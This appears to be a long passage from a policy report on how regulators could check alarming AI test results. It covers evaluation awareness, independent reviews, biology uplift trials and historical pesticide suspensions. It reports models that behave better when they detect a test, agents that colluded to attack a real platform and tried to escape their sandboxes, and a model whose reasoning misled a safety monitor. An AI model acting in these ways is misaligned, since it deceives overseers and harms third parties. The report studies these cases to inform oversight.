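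When a behaviour is rare, even a small grading error rate can produce more false flags than real cases. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts and the model misbehaves once in 1,000 trials. In 10,000 trials, the grader will flag about 100 harmless transcripts and at most about ten that show real misbehaviour. Someone who reads the flagged transcripts can quickly correct these errors, and may also notice that a tool had crashed or that the model had practically been instructed to misbehave.

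Finding what a grader missed is harder. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and reported three on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts, but a reviewer from the same family of models may share some of their blind spots. It would be sensible to have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the automated search had cleared.

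### Running the test on other models

Running the same test on older and rival models shows whether the finding is specific to the suspected model. Anthropic made this comparison for Fable 5 after the shutdown, too late to affect the decision to issue the order.

Small numbers can also mislead when comparing models. If a new model fails three times in 200 trials and an older one never does, the new one may not be worse. When both fail at the same rate and there are three failures between them, all three will come from the new model about one time in eight. Testers also need to put similar effort into each model. If they spend a week on one and an hour on the other, the difference in results will mostly reflect the difference in effort. If a task is easy, every model may pass it, and the test won't show which of them could manage a harder one.

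Testers who agree on how models rank may still disagree about why. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The reason could have been improved training, or that the newer models realised they were being tested. Moving customers to a newer model would reduce the danger if training made the difference, but might not if the newer models behaved well because they were being tested.

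### When a model recognises a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to judge which were tests. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 0.83, and a group of humans scored 0.92. Both models and humans did better on transcripts of AI agents doing tasks than on ordinary chats.

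A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. But OpenAI says such awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Longterm Wiki, a site that summarises AI safety research, Anthropic's researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, by suppressing an internal signal that separated tests from conversations. The share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Changing a model's internals can have side effects, so awareness may not explain the whole increase, but the original score of 0% probably made the model look safer than it was.

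The site also reports that in one experiment, training OpenAI's o3 against scheming cut its covert actions from 13% to 0.4% of cases, while signs of test awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. That increase is too small to explain most of the improvement, unless the model often recognised the tests without writing that it had.

A result can also be too alarming if the model thinks it is in an exercise, because it may do what it thinks the exercise calls for, such as attacking a target it believes is fake. In the tests that led to the four break-ins, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. This is a partial excuse at best, and Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

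Testers can check whether a result overstates or understates the problem by rerunning the scenario without the giveaways, for example by replacing invented company names and implausibly convenient files with realistic ones. If the misbehaviour disappears, the original result was probably too alarming, and if it gets worse, the original was too mild. Replayed conversations help because they start from real use. In OpenAI's simulation study, the rates at which models showed signs of test awareness were much closer to those in real traffic than the rates in traditional tests were. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly combines fixed tests with monitoring, simulation and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

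None of this guarantees that a model has mistaken a test for real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

### Getting a second team to repeat it

Independent testers can catch mistakes that the original team keeps making. They should get the claim and the original materials, but also build some scenarios of their own, since a team that reuses everything will repeat any faults in the original test. A second positive result raises the probability that the danger is real, though by less if both teams relied on the same flawed grader.

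The usual obstacle to checking a finding is lack of access. As of early 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on, according to the paper on pre- and post-mitigation testing. They also rarely see private user conversations. OpenAI has tried running its simulation on WildChat, a public collection of chats, so that outsiders could do the same, and the results still gave useful information about misbehaviour in real use.

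METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's internal assessments. These reviews examine the company's evidence and reasoning without repeating its experiments, but they can still reveal weaknesses in an assessment. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low, though not negligible. But the reviewers thought test awareness might have weakened the company's alignment assessment, and they pointed to minor misbehaviour that the company had missed. They were more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

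METR was more critical in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

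That doubt matters if a developer answers an alarming test with a reassuring assessment. The assessment does little to rebut the test if it would have looked much the same had the danger been greater. If the developer considers the model safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, better elicitation could undermine that conclusion without any change to the model.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

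More access doesn't always produce agreement. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the private evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions.

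### How long the checks take

Computing time is rarely the bottleneck. If each trial takes ten minutes and 500 can run at once, 30,000 trials take ten hours. Reading is slower, since 200 transcripts at fifteen minutes each take 50 hours, or a long day for five readers. A developer that keeps good records can confirm in about an hour which version the testers used. It can also run the test on rival models the same day if it has accounts with their makers.

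For a specific jailbreak or a narrow capability, the developer could probably finish everything except the independent repetition in two or three days. A second team might need a few more days to repeat the test, if it already has access and a contract. The British testers' attack on Fable 5 took less than three days in all. A pause of about a week would usually be enough to check a finding like Amazon's.

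Questions about a model's propensities take longer to answer. METR published its March review about a month after the date of the report it examined. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside four companies, also had an assessment window of a month. Anthropic's wider assessment came nearly six weeks after it first disclosed the break-ins, and METR's review of the August risk report did not appear until 20 October. These were broad investigations, and a team checking a single behaviour could work faster. Still, a suspension that had to wait for a full independent review of a model's propensities could easily last longer than the eighteen days Fable 5 spent offline.

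## Judging what a test result says about danger in use

Testers who have confirmed a finding know what the model did in the test, but to judge whether the model is likely to hurt anyone, they also have to consider who might use it and what defences those people would meet. Harm from misuse depends on six things: the model can do the task, someone who wants to do harm gets its help with that task, that person has whatever else they need, they go ahead, the attempt works, and existing defences fail to stop it.

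### The chain from test to harm

Suppose 1,000 people a year want to carry out a particular attack with a model's help. The figures are invented, and each percentage applies only to what remains after the steps above it.

| Step | Share that gets through | Left per year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's help is good enough for the real task | 50% | 500 | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
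| They get the help despite the safeguards | 10% | 50 | Safeguard tests |
| They have the money, materials and skills they still need | 10% | 5 | Expert judgement, intelligence |
| They go ahead | 20% | 1 | Crime records, monitoring of users |
| The attempt works | 10% | 0.1 | Trials with human participants, in part |
| Existing defences fail | 50% | 0.05 | Exercises, records of past attacks |

The resulting estimate is one harmful attack every twenty years. If a capability test shows that the model's help is always good enough, the first share doubles and the estimate becomes one attack every ten years. If a safeguard test finds a universal jailbreak that anyone can use, the second share rises tenfold and the estimate becomes one attack every two years. With both findings, the estimate is one attack a year.

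These steps are not independent, because people who can get past a safeguard are probably more likely than average to have a laboratory or a team. If half of them had these resources instead of a tenth, the estimate would be five times higher. Errors also multiply, so if each of the six shares could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 64. The calculation still helps officials find where they disagree. For example, two officials may accept the same test result but differ tenfold in their estimates of how many people would go ahead.

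No test of a model can settle that last question, but monitoring real users gives some evidence. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Such cases show that trained people ask for this kind of help, but they are weaker evidence that those people intend harm, since legitimate research can look the same.

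### Uplift, and what to compare a model with

Some attacks would happen even without the model. Uplift is the amount a model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. If 1,000 people would carry out 0.05 attacks a year with the model and 0.04 with only search engines and textbooks, the model adds 0.01. Taking it offline would prevent one attack every hundred years, even though attackers would use it in one attack every twenty years.

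*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, defines material uplift as the increase in an adversary's capability beyond what is possible with other public research or tools, such as internet search, open literature and community forums. It applies the term only to scenarios aimed at a hundred or more casualties.

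How dangerous a test result makes a model look depends on what the model is compared with. Comparing it with a search engine shows how much AI has changed what attackers can do, and comparing it with an older model shows what the new release added. For a decision about suspending a single model, the main comparison is with competing models that would remain available, because attackers would switch to those.

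Reflection, an AI developer, made this last comparison for its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, a rival model already available. Participants using Beam produced fewer plans that scored above zero, and their best score was lower. The trial covered one pathogen and was so small that it could detect only a very large difference. Reflection treats it as one piece of evidence among several.

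A fair comparison has to measure the help each model will actually give an attacker. If a rival model has the same ability but reliably refuses harmful requests, attackers cannot switch to it. Testing both models with their safeguards off would not show this difference.

Judging each model only against its rivals can also let the whole field become more dangerous. Suppose five companies in turn release a model that makes attackers 20% more effective than any model already on sale does. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after the fifth release attackers are about two and a half times as effective as at the start. Two companies with equally dangerous models can also each cite the other's product as a reason not to suspend their own, so neither model is ever suspended.

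This is a serious objection to using rivals as the only comparison. It is a weaker argument for suspending one model alone, because that would cut off the model's honest users while attackers moved to a competitor. It is better to also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what novices can do with the internet and no AI. If a model provides a large uplift over that baseline but none over its rivals, regulators have a reason to act on all the models together. If one of them is open-weight and cannot be recalled, regulators may have to strengthen the defences against the attack instead.

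Anthropic answered Amazon's report by pointing out that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had the same ability. This was a good reason not to single out Fable 5, but the comparison alone could not show that the ability was harmless. When other models share an ability found in a test, that is a reason to check them too.

### What the biology trials found

The best evidence on whether test scores predict what people can do with a model's help comes from biology, where researchers have run randomised trials. By early 2025 the scores looked alarming. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post on the largest of these trials.

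Earlier trials had tested planning on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes one in which the research institute RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. In its own trial, OpenAI found no statistically significant effect for GPT-4 either. Both trials were small, and RAND used models from the summer of 2023.

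Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

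The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

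The trial is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial lost much of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The trial measured one step in the chain, whether an attempt works, and supplied much of the rest. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and models without safety classifiers, and they did not have to obtain materials or complete the separate tasks as one project. The trial also did not include people with laboratory training, who may get more out of a model because they can recognise a bad answer. Anthropic's September cases involved scientists, so novices are not the only people to worry about.

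A lack of hands-on skill may only partly explain the novices' results. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with getting a planning step right, which could be done entirely on a computer, but only 29 went on to use a workable plan in the laboratory. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

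That 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with a good plan, since people who planned well were perhaps better at laboratory work too. But if bad advice held many participants back, better models could produce more uplift without any change in the participants. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on inexperience as a barrier, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

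Uplift is larger for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be a ratio of odds, so it looks larger than the change in accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, draws the same contrast between digital analysis and physical work. It also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance is only the first step of the chain, but the 2025 models often failed at it.

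Test scores have become harder to interpret. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test questions no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think matter more for real-world risk. A small rise in a total score can therefore hide a larger rise on those tasks.

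Experts are not very good at predicting how much an AI model will help people in practice. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory results before they came out. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, but they also expected AI to help more than it did.

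Respondents to the same survey also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 0.7% when they were asked to suppose that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished in a new trial. They therefore expected a fivefold effect in the laboratory to roughly double the final risk. That makes sense because the definition also covers laboratory accidents, which don't depend on novices using a chatbot. These figures are opinions, however, and the same group had just misjudged the actual trial.

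So a high score on a biology test is weak evidence that novices could build a weapon, and the null result from Hong and colleagues' 2025 trial offers little reassurance about a model released in late 2026. A new trial would be the best way to find out, but far too slow for an urgent decision. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and the paper didn't appear until the following February.

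### The break-ins of July to September 2026

For propensity findings, the steps leading to harm are different because the model can cause harm without a malicious user. The model has to encounter a situation that triggers the behaviour, attempt the harmful action, have the tools and permissions to carry it out, and get past any monitoring. Incidents disclosed between July and September gave unusually direct evidence about the second step, attempting the action.

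In July, OpenAI ran hacking exercises with tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because an error in the exercise had made their task impossible. They seem to have been trying to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers, and they joined the attack despite recognising that it went beyond their assignment.

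The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The broad finding is still hard to dismiss because it is based on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

Testing the agents one at a time would probably have missed part of this danger. The agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group.

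In Anthropic's four break-ins, the models were working alone. In July the company had called the break-ins closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. To test that explanation, Anthropic reran the transcripts from chosen points and altered the evidence about whether the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much as before when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

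The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so the original run had made it look safer than it was.

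The break-ins show that test findings about a model's tendencies can be real warnings. In tests of earlier models, Anthropic had seen milder versions of the biased reasoning and recklessness behind the break-ins. The break-ins also show that such tests can be badly wrong about severity. Before release, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task cannot be done. The version trained without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within normal variation and staff found that version more usable. Anthropic therefore released it, a choice the company now calls a mistake.

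After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise similar to those that had gone wrong. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 had scored about the same as its predecessor on the earlier tests, but it was a clear outlier on the new one.

Those percentages show how often the models misbehaved when an automated tester was trying to provoke them, not how often they would cause harm in use. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a correct belief that something about the setting was fake. Anthropic also does not know how often real users create the same conditions. Suppose people start 10 million sessions a day. If one session in a million creates those conditions, a model that misbehaves in 82% of such sessions will do so about eight times a day. If one in a billion does, it will misbehave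 about three times a year.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. But in Anthropic's own simulated coding tasks, which involved no hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in about 60% of runs. Faulty internet settings don't fully explain the behaviour either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's separate incident, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

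Whether such a finding justifies a suspension depends heavily on the safeguards around the product. Anthropic calculated that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But one of Anthropic's internal monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. The two models differ only in their safeguards, so the finding is more worrying for the partners who use Mythos 5 than for the public using Fable 5.

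### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic has proposed a standard way to judge the severity of jailbreaks. On 30 June, as the US controls on Fable 5 ended, it suggested scoring each jailbreak on four criteria. After the model came back, Anthropic expanded the proposal in a draft that combines the scores into five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

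Imagine that a tester discovers a way of wording requests that gets a model to find serious flaws in widely used software. It might score as follows:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The model finds dangerous flaws that no other available model can, and saves experts weeks of work, so this gets the top score of 4.
- Breadth is the number of different tasks or targets the technique works on. It works for several kinds of flaw but won't get the model to write malware, so the score is in the middle.
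- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack. The wording works on the first or second try and the model does most of the remaining work, so the score is high.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. The tester needed months of specialist work and has told only the developer, so the score is 0.

If the four criteria count equally, the total is somewhat above the middle of the range. If someone posted the wording online the next day, discoverability would rise to its maximum even though the model hadn't changed. If a rival model found the same flaws just as well, capability gain would fall to zero. The draft stops the scoring there and classes the jailbreak as CJS-0, however easy and well known it is. If Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding is accurate, the jailbreak Amazon found would score at or near zero.

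Assessors may raise the level set by the total score, but they may not lower it. They might raise it if no quick fix exists, or if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely deployed software. The ban on lowering it guards against a developer arguing a high score down afterwards, but the developer may still have considerable influence over the initial score for capability gain.

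Adding the scores makes sense on a scale where each step means several times more danger, because adding points then resembles multiplying the underlying quantities, as the chain from test to harm requires. It is also reasonable that a zero for discoverability does not cancel the other scores, because a secret technique can leak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposed scale with CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws, and with EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. The scale is more like CVSS than EPSS, since it does not estimate how many people would try the attack or whether existing defences would stop them. It also does not cover a model's own propensities.

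The draft's CJS level also depends on a comparison with rivals, and it shares that comparison's weakness. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month would have been severe, but the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects it. The lower score is right for a flaw that defenders have had years to repair. It would be less justified if the score fell only because a competitor had released an equally dangerous model, since defenders would be no safer. Recording the uplift over a fixed baseline beside the CJS level would distinguish the two cases.

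The June proposal was vague about what should follow from a high score. Anthropic promised to immediately start adding preliminary protections for the most severe class of jailbreak, but its example was one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks, so the evidence would come after harm had begun.

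## Products stopped on animal data, laboratory tests or calculations

Regulators of pesticides, reactors, medicines and medical devices have long had to decide what to do about products that test badly but have not hurt anyone they can identify. In the cases below, from 1974 to 2024, officials based their decisions on evidence ranging from tumours in mice to a faulty sum in a computer program, and never on an injury to a person.

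### Aldrin and dieldrin

Aldrin and dieldrin are insecticides that American farmers used mainly against soil pests in corn. Aldrin turns into dieldrin in the ground, so regulators treated them as one problem. Farmers used almost 12 million pounds of aldrin in 1972, and Shell was the only US manufacturer.

A company may sell a pesticide in the United States only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. The agency can cancel a registration, but the manufacturer can first demand a full hearing, which may last years. If the agency's head finds an "imminent hazard", the EPA can suspend the registration while the cancellation case goes on.

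The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked for a suspension in December 1970. According to *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., the EPA began cancelling the registrations in March 1971 but refused to suspend them in the meantime because it thought the danger was mostly theoretical. It refused again in December 1972. Cancellation hearings opened in August 1973 and were still going a year later, when the EPA's administrator, Russell Train, changed his mind.

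On 2 August 1974 Train gave notice that he intended to suspend aldrin and dieldrin. Herbert Perlman, an administrative judge, held a hearing that lasted about a month and ruled on 20 September that the chemicals were an imminent hazard, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Aldrin/Dieldrin Suspension Upheld* (1974). Train suspended them on 1 October. The suspension procedure took 60 days, after almost four years of argument about whether to start it.

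Train's main evidence was that the chemicals caused tumours in five strains of mice. He also saw a "strong probability" that they caused cancer in rats, though Perlman had been unwilling to call the rat results conclusive. Some of the evidence came from three government studies of the early 1960s, whose original reports described benign tumours. Pathologists had since re-examined the microscope slides, and by 1974 scientists found the label "benign" less reassuring. Better measurements had also found more dieldrin in food than expected. Shell was about to start production for the 1975 season.

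Nobody knew whether the chemicals had given anyone cancer. Surveys from 1970 to 1972 found dieldrin in more than 96% of human fat samples, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Time's *The Dieldrin Dilemma* reported Shell's position that no evidence showed the mouse results applied to humans. The company also argued that mouse livers are unusually prone to cancer. The appeals judges answered that tumours had appeared even in strains known for resisting them, and that respected institutions used mice to predict cancer in other species. They conceded that nobody could calculate the human risk precisely from the mouse results, but thought the results were good enough to show that harm was likely.

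The EPA banned aldrin and dieldrin in 1974 for everything except termite control and in 1987 for all uses, according to the fact sheet *What is Aldrin/Dieldrin?*

### What "imminent hazard" means

The judges considered a pesticide an imminent hazard if it had a "substantial likelihood" of doing serious harm during the one or two years that cancellation would take. Exposure during the hearings was enough, even if nobody developed cancer in that time, because the damage would be irreversible and might not show for many years.

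Under this reading, the result of the test depends partly on how long the procedure takes. If a product does harm at a steady rate, a two-year hearing allows twice as much harm as a one-year hearing, so a slow procedure makes a suspension easier to justify. Train gave the unexpected length of the aldrin hearings as one of his reasons for the suspension.

The test also takes account of a product's benefits, because the statute defines an imminent hazard in terms of unreasonable risk, which the EPA must judge in light of economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. In *Dow Chemical v. Blum* (1979), a federal court in Michigan told the agency to consider how serious, immediate and probable the harm is, how the product benefits the public, and how good the information is. The EPA still used these factors in an order published in the Federal Register (2024).

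The same court allowed the EPA, in an emergency, to suspend a product before holding a hearing if serious harm is likely within the few months a suspension hearing would take. The harm has to be likely sooner when a manufacturer has less chance to argue before losing its sales.

| Measure | When the manufacturer can have its hearing | Period in which serious harm must be likely |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Before sales stop | No fixed period |
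| Suspension | Before sales stop, on a fast timetable | The year or two that cancellation takes |
| Emergency suspension | After sales stop | The three or four months that a suspension hearing takes |

The appeals judges asked whether the record contained substantial evidence for Train's conclusion, and they accepted that the same record might also have supported the opposite one. Shell could not defeat the order by citing respectable scientists if other respectable scientists supported the EPA. The ruling therefore shows how little evidence the law requires for a suspension. Because the judges did not decide for themselves whether aldrin causes cancer, the ruling does not independently confirm that Train was right.

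### Heptachlor, chlordane and the burden of proof

In July 1975 Train moved to stop the manufacture of two related insecticides, heptachlor and chlordane, which people also used at home and in their gardens. EPA's *Train Stops Manufacture of Heptachlor/Chlordane, Cites Imminent Cancer Risk* (1975) lists his reasons. The chemicals had caused cancer in mice and rats, and about 98% of people sampled had residues in their tissue. One breakdown product crossed the placenta. During the 18 months that cancellation might take, more than 38 million pounds would enter the environment. The Department of Agriculture estimated that losing these chemicals along with aldrin and dieldrin would reduce the corn crop by at most 0.4%.

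Perlman again held the hearing, but this time he recommended against suspension. He was "hesitantly unwilling" to find that the chemicals were conclusively carcinogenic in laboratory animals. Train overruled him on 24 December, saying Perlman should have asked whether this was probable, not whether it was conclusive. The D.C. Circuit agreed with Train in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977).

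The evidence was stronger than Perlman's hesitation suggests. Train relied on five studies in mice and one in rats, and none of them was negative. Five consultants to the manufacturer, Velsicol, agreed with five EPA witnesses that the treated animals had developed cell changes indicating malignancy. Much of the remaining dispute was about whether pathologists could call a growth cancer before it had spread. The human studies were too weak to support a conclusion that the chemicals were safe, and the EPA did not rely on them to show harm.

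Velsicol also argued that the EPA should have to prove the hazard, because a suspension is such a drastic step. The judges divided the burden between the EPA and the manufacturer. The EPA must first present evidence that the pesticide is dangerous. If it does, the manufacturer must show that the product should stay on sale, and loses if the evidence leaves the matter in doubt.

Manufacturers have carried the burden of proof since 1964. Before then, a manufacturer could insist that the government register a pesticide even if officials thought it was dangerous, and the government then had to prove in court that the product broke the law. Congress shifted the burden so that the public would not bear the risk while officials gathered evidence. The judges saw no reason to shift it back for suspensions, since people face the same danger during a suspension hearing as at any other time, and the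 manufacturer has or should have the relevant information. A later Department of Justice brief cites the case for the rule that the burden stays with the manufacturer throughout.

The rule mattered in the chlordane case. Velsicol argued that the tests showed nothing about garden use, because the mice had swallowed the chemical while gardeners were more likely to inhale it or get it on their skin. But the EPA had shown a hazard by one route and found residues in human tissue, so the judges expected Velsicol to explain why the other routes would be harmless. It offered no explanation, and the judges rejected its argument.

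Train let production for corn continue until August 1976 so that farmers could learn to check their fields for pests and treat only where necessary. He also allowed some smaller uses, such as controlling ants on pineapples, where exposure was low and growers had no good alternative. The judges accepted these exceptions, but in both cases they told the EPA to reconsider his decision to let people use up existing stocks. In the second case they called that decision arbitrary because nobody had asked how much was left.

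### DCPA

The EPA's most recent case, on the weedkiller DCPA, depended on a single study that arrived more than six years late. Farmers used DCPA, sold as Dacthal, mainly on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. By 1999 the agency had seen signs that it affected the thyroid in rats. In 2013 it required the only manufacturer, AMVAC, to submit more than 20 studies, including one on thyroid effects before and after birth. The thyroid study was due in January 2016. EPA (2024) reports that AMVAC delivered it in August 2022, after the agency had threatened to suspend DCPA for missing data.

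In the study, pregnant rats received various daily doses of DCPA. Thyroid hormone levels fell in the fetuses at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, while ten times that dose did not harm the mothers' thyroids. The highest dose that did not affect the fetuses was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram.

EPA scientists calculated a limit for people by dividing 0.1 by ten, because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by ten again, because some people are more sensitive than others. The result was 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day. They then estimated workers' doses of DCPA, assuming that 15% of what lands on the skin is absorbed. Their highest estimate, for people who mix, load or spray the product, was 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day, more than twice the dose that affected fetal rats and about 2,400 times the limit.

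The EPA normally expresses this comparison as a margin of exposure, which is the dose with no effect in animals divided by the dose people get. For DCPA it wanted a margin of at least 100. Even with the best protective equipment, 37 of 39 spraying and handling tasks had margins below that, the lowest being 0.065. The press release describes some pregnant workers' exposure as four to 20 times what is safe for unborn babies. That figure apparently compares the workers' dose directly with the dose that had no effect in rats, without the hundredfold safety allowance.

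The danger extended to people who did not handle the chemical. Workers had to stay out of treated fields for 12 hours under the label rules, but the EPA found that residues could remain unsafe for 25 days or more. Drifting spray could be a concern more than 300 feet from a field.

In its Federal Register order, the EPA does not identify any child harmed by DCPA, and it argues that such a child would be hard to recognise. Disrupted thyroid hormones before birth can lead to low birth weight, lower IQ and poorer motor skills, but a doctor who saw these problems years later would be unlikely to trace them to a pesticide. If so, the EPA could have waited indefinitely for a confirmed injury.

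The EPA issued the emergency order, its first in almost 40 years, on 6 August 2024, two years after it received the thyroid study. It had finished its exposure assessment in May 2023 and then spent about a year discussing restrictions with AMVAC. This delay is a better argument for having acted sooner than for waiting four more months for a hearing. The legal test concerns future risk, and the earlier delay did nothing to protect women who would be working in the fields during those four months.

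AMVAC had already voluntarily stopped selling DCPA in April, but farmers still had supplies and the EPA could not enforce the company's promise. The agency therefore also banned all use of existing stocks, which Train had not done in the 1970s. It expected almost no effect on consumers, but thought growers of crops such as bok choy and kale could lose up to 20% of their revenue.

AMVAC quickly gave up its remaining US products. According to EPA (2024), it said in a letter of 19 August that it would cancel them, and it later decided to do the same abroad. The EPA made the US cancellation final that autumn.

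### Five reactors and an error in addition

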